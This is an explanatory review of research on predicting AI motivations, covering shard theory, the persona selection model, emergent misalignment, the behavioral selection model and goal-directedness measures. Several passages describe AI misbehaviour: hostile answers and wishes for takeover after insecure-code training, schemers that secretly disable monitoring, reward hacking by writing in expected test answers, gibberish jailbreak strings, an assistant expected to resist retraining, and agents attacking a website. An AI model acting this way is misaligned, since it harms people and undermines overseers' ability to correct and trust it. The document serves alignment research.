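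A planner with a fixed utility function could also alternate between the two targets. If it valued both and discounted the future, it would go to the cheese when the cheese was close enough. But its choice would depend only on how far it had to walk, whereas the network's choice also depended on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even when the researchers allowed for the number of steps. The network was more likely to go to cheese just behind a wall than to cheese the same number of steps away but further off in a straight line.

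Mini and colleagues also examined the 128 "channels" about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, and found that 11 had high values at the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

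Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in these channels often drew the network towards the matching part of the maze, but the control was limited. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the network's average probability of taking each correct step towards a chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At those rates, it would follow a ten-step path without a mistake about 1% of the time with one channel edited and 3% with all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

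The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it concerns one kind of small network in one game. It also illustrates the main objection to shard theory, that it makes few precise predictions. A prediction that the network would sometimes go to the cheese and sometimes to the corner would have been correct whether it reached the cheese in 10% of mazes or 90%. The theory did not specify the three measurements or their weights beforehand. Nobody has precisely defined a shard or given a general procedure for finding one, and an analyst who can add shards and triggers freely can account for any behaviour, just as she can by adding outcomes to a utility function. The theory would be easier to refute if its supporters used the training record to list the triggers before running the test.

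### Characters learned from text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including novels, speeches and forum arguments. To predict such text well, the model has to represent what different people know, want and are likely to say. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that the model learns to simulate many characters in this way, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They credit the general idea to earlier writers.

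Marks and colleagues forecast the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would answer the request that way, and they predict that the assistant will become more like that character. For instance, developers who don't want an assistant to reveal its instructions could train it to say that it has none or to say that it can't discuss them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

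They also use the model to make predictions about a trained assistant. If the assistant dislikes answering harmful requests, they expect it to also dislike being retrained to answer them, as a person with those values would. A utility function fitted only to requests could not supply this prediction, because retraining is a new kind of outcome.

Behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against the account, and language models do produce some. Some models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 despite being good at mathematics, and strings of apparent gibberish can make some models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues explain these cases by saying that the model simulates the assistant badly, as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water might give a character the wrong figure. That may be correct, but if every odd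 behaviour counts as bad simulation, no behaviour could count against the account. A fairer test would be to look for a model that skilfully pursues a goal that no plausible character would have.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. Networks that learn chess from scratch by reinforcement learning become highly capable without any characters to draw on, so more reinforcement learning might also give language models goals that belong to no character. They did not find the account less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training, but they describe this as an impression and did not measure it.

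One of their experiments shows preferences affecting text that the assistant isn't supposed to write. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a probability question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 combinations of preferred and less preferred tasks, whereas the underlying model, before its training as an assistant, was usually close to even.

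Preferences measured in one setting predicted behaviour in a very different one. But as with the harmful outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, the result may partly reflect a trained aversion to harmful text rather than a general ranking of tasks.

### A test case: emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored. On eight questions they had selected, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

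Two controls help to identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become hostile, so further training on code was not enough to cause the hostility. Models also did not become hostile when they were trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class on security. That code was as insecure as the code that produced hostile models, so something about the request must have made the difference.

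The persona account explains this by treating each training example as evidence about the assistant's character. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are three possible characters, with starting probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%. They write insecure code 1%, 30% and 90% of the time when nobody asks for it, and all three write it 90% of the time when someone does. Bayes's rule then gives the following probabilities.

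| Character | At first | After one unrequested example | After two unrequested examples | After any number of requested examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 97% | 39% | 1% | 97% |
| Careless | 2% | 24% | 18% | 2% |
| Malicious | 1% | 36% | 81% | 1% |

Requested examples don't change the probabilities, because all three characters are equally likely to provide them. The table also shows why the analogy with Bayes's rule can't be exact. After 6,000 unrequested examples, the honest character should have almost no probability left, yet GPT-4o still answered most of the selected questions normally. It might have been simulating a malicious character who usually hides his intentions, but that explanation would fit almost any rate of hostile answers. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version, in which training only updates probabilities, somewhat too strong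 for the evidence.

Later work on the internal cause supports the broader account. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training of this kind and found patterns that became more active in the hostile models. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the model's answers more hostile, and suppressing it made them less so. If the hostility were unrelated to characters learned from text, it would probably not have involved that feature.

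A utility function fitted to GPT-4o before the extra training would not have predicted the hostility. It would have shown that the model preferred human welfare to harm, but a utility function contains no rule for how further training will change those preferences. The most natural revision would have been to raise the utility of insecure code, which would not have helped predict how the model would answer someone who is bored.

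A utility function fitted afterwards to coding choices alone would have done no better, because hostility to people would not have been among the outcomes. A broad questionnaire like Mazeika and colleagues' might have revealed the change, but the analyst would have discovered the hostility by asking about it, and the function could at best have predicted it in other settings.

Even then, the usual model of noisy choice might have described it badly. Suppose a hostile character appears in a fifth of conversations and reverses every preference. If the ordinary character prefers x to y and y to z, the system will choose x over y 80% of the time, and likewise y over z and x over z. A Thurstonian model fitted to the first two comparisons would predict about 95% for the third, because it assumes that one chooser is making random errors. When a question is repeated within a conversation, both answers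 should be hostile 4% of the time if hostility comes from independent errors, but 20% of the time if one character lasts for the whole conversation.

The persona account did not clearly predict the result either. Marks and colleagues call it surprising and explain it afterwards. Insecure code is also evidence of carelessness, so the account alone does not determine how much hostility to expect. The account gives a firmer prediction of what happens when the request changes, and developers now use this effect deliberately. In "inoculation prompting", they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, so that the behaviour reflects less badly on the assistant's character.

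### Motivations that training would select

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published the behavioral selection model, a way to predict a trained system's motivations by working out which ones would have caused the behaviour that training reinforces. Its basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", meaning any pattern of processing that influences what the system does. Patterns that lead to rewarded actions are more likely to survive training and to influence the system once people are using it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the two researchers, describes three kinds of motivation that this process could favour.

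A fitness-seeker wants reward, or continued influence over the system's behaviour, for its own sake. A schemer wants something else in the long term, such as power, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims, such as making tests pass or flattering users, that happened to score well in training.

Suppose that training rewards a coding system whenever its program passes some tests, and that the easiest way to pass is to write the expected answers into the program. All three motivations lead the system to cheat in this way. The table extends the example to two new situations.

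| Motivation | The system can alter the program that scores it | The system can secretly disable its monitoring, with no effect on its score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for its own sake | Alters it if this raises the score | Has no reason to |
| Long-term power | Alters it if this helps to keep its influence | Disables the monitoring if it expects to succeed |
| A collection of habits that scored well | Probably continues to write in the answers | Probably does nothing unusual |

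An observer who had fitted "wants to pass tests" to the training record would have predicted none of these differences. But forecasters can't tell from the selection model which row is right, because all three motivations earn the same reward in training. Turner's reply about rubbish and reward has the same ambiguity. To choose a row, forecasters need to know which motivations the network already has or can learn most easily. They can try to infer this from the order in which the system earned its rewards, as in shard theory, or from the text it was trained on, as in the persona account.

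Emergent misalignment shows why the extra information matters. Either a habit of writing insecure code or a general ill will towards people would have produced the code in Betley and colleagues' examples. Training didn't reward or penalise hostile conversation, so selection alone gave no reason to expect it. A motivation that repeatedly lowered a system's score in training and still came to dominate its behaviour would be a clear counterexample to the selection model. But without independent evidence of what the motivation was, defenders could reply that it must have helped in some unnoticed way.

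The follow-up post says that the model leaves out reflection, meaning a system thinking about and revising its own aims, and that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. It also predicts that systems that remember more and communicate with each other will change while people are using them, as human cultures have changed what people want. If so, forecasts based only on training would become less reliable over time.

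According to Levine, a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training is an important advance still to come. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* suggests working in the other direction, using a method called inverse constitution learning. A constitution is a written statement of the principles a model should follow, and researchers would use a model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity to reconstruct the principles it actually follows. Sentences can express exceptions that would be awkward to put into numbers, but the method would face the same ambiguity as inverse reinforcement learning. For example, if someone might have noticed cheating in every recorded case, the record would fit both "don't cheat" and "don't cheat when someone might notice".

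### Measuring how much a goal predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. Levine thinks the stance is increasingly useful for AI agents, though not for calculators. But an agent's goals may change. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents tried to break into the website of the AI company Hugging Face, a goal they had adopted from another agent. A utility function fitted to their earlier work would probably not have included that goal.

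In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It compares predictions based on a goal with guessing at random. Suppose an agent chooses among k actions, and let Q(a) be the expected utility of action a under some proposed utility function. The proposed goal predicts action a with probability

p(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)),

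where the sum runs over all the available actions b, and β again measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. Random guessing gives every action a probability of 1/k. For a single decision, the score is

G = max over β of the average of log₂[p(a) / (1/k)],

where the average is over the actions the agent actually takes. For a series of decisions, the scores add up.

Consider a robot that can move in four directions, one of which is best for reaching its charger while the other three are equally bad. If it always takes the best direction, p(a) can be as close to 1 as we like, and the score is log₂(4) = 2 bits. If it takes the best direction 80% of the time and each of the others equally often, the best value of β gives them probabilities of 0.8 and about 0.067. The score is then

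0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.067/0.25) ≈ 0.96 bits.

A robot that moves at random scores 0, because no goal predicts it better than guessing does.

A trivial utility function, such as one that rewards a twitching robot for twitching exactly as it does, would still get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore have the analyst choose which features of the world the utility function may depend on, so the score also depends on that choice.

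A high score also shows only fit. To test transfer, we could fix both the utility function and β in one setting and calculate the score in another. Suppose a robot took the direction that was best for reaching the charger 99% of the time in its training rooms. We move the charger, and the robot now takes the best direction only half the time. With β unchanged, its average score is

0.5 × log₂(0.99/0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.0033/0.25) ≈ −2.1 bits.

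The negative number means that someone who trusted the goal would have predicted worse than someone guessing at random. This is partly because the almost perfect training record justified a high β, and the measure penalises confident mistakes heavily.

This kind of score does not separate an agent's goals from its abilities. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that compares an agent's performance with what its abilities should allow. Arghal and colleagues report that Everitt's team found language models' goal-directedness to be distinct from their performance and fairly consistent across tasks. This consistency is some evidence that a goal description can carry over from one task to another.

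Levine also describes active inference, an alternative from neuroscience that doesn't start from utilities. The agent has a probability distribution g over what it would like to observe, and acts to make its observations match g. An animal that strongly "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and looks for warmth. This part of its behaviour is equivalent to maximising a utility of log g for each observation. But the agent also values information for its own sake, so it may open a door even when nothing behind it could affect what it does next. An ordinary utility maximiser would open the door only if looking might help it later, or if its utility function assigned value to looking itself.

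### Reading an agent's beliefs

Knowing an agent's goal can also help an observer work out its beliefs. Suppose an agent wants to cure patients. It thinks treatment B cures 60% of patients with one gene and none of the others, and that treatment A works only on the others. The observer varies the share of patients without the gene, and the agent switches from B to A when that share reaches 40%. At that point it must expect the two treatments to cure equally many people. If x is the cure rate it expects from A,

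0.4 × x = 0.6 × 0.6,

so x = 0.9. Levine explains how Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt extended this method into a theorem. An agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings reveals an approximate model of how those surroundings work, and the approximation improves as the agent gets closer to optimal. The observer must already know the utility function, and the theorem doesn't cover decisions that change the surroundings themselves.

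Arghal and colleagues instead tried to read beliefs directly from the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, the model that sometimes made detours for a useless key. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the agent's map of each maze from this activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but represented walls poorly.

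Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's mistakes would have been right on its own map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. They take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map, not from a lack of goal-directedness. But a move can be right on an inaccurate map by chance, especially in an open maze, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

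The reconstructed map predicted the model's moves less well than the real maze did. Averaged over maze sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the reconstructed map and 86.9% in the real maze. The figure for the reconstructed map rose above the real maze's when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal. But this also allows more moves to count as correct, which may explain part of the improvement.

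They also trained probes to read the model's planned moves. The best one identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about the maze and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It rarely recovered longer plans, getting the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time. The percentages for optimal moves are not directly comparable with these, because several moves can be equally good, but assuming that the model was heading for the goal the researchers had stated in the prompt still accounted for most of what it did.

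Being able to read information from a network's internal activity does not show that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of a model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they altered every layer at once. They could not find one place in the network that controlled where the model was heading, whereas Mini and colleagues could often redirect their much smaller maze network by changing a single number.
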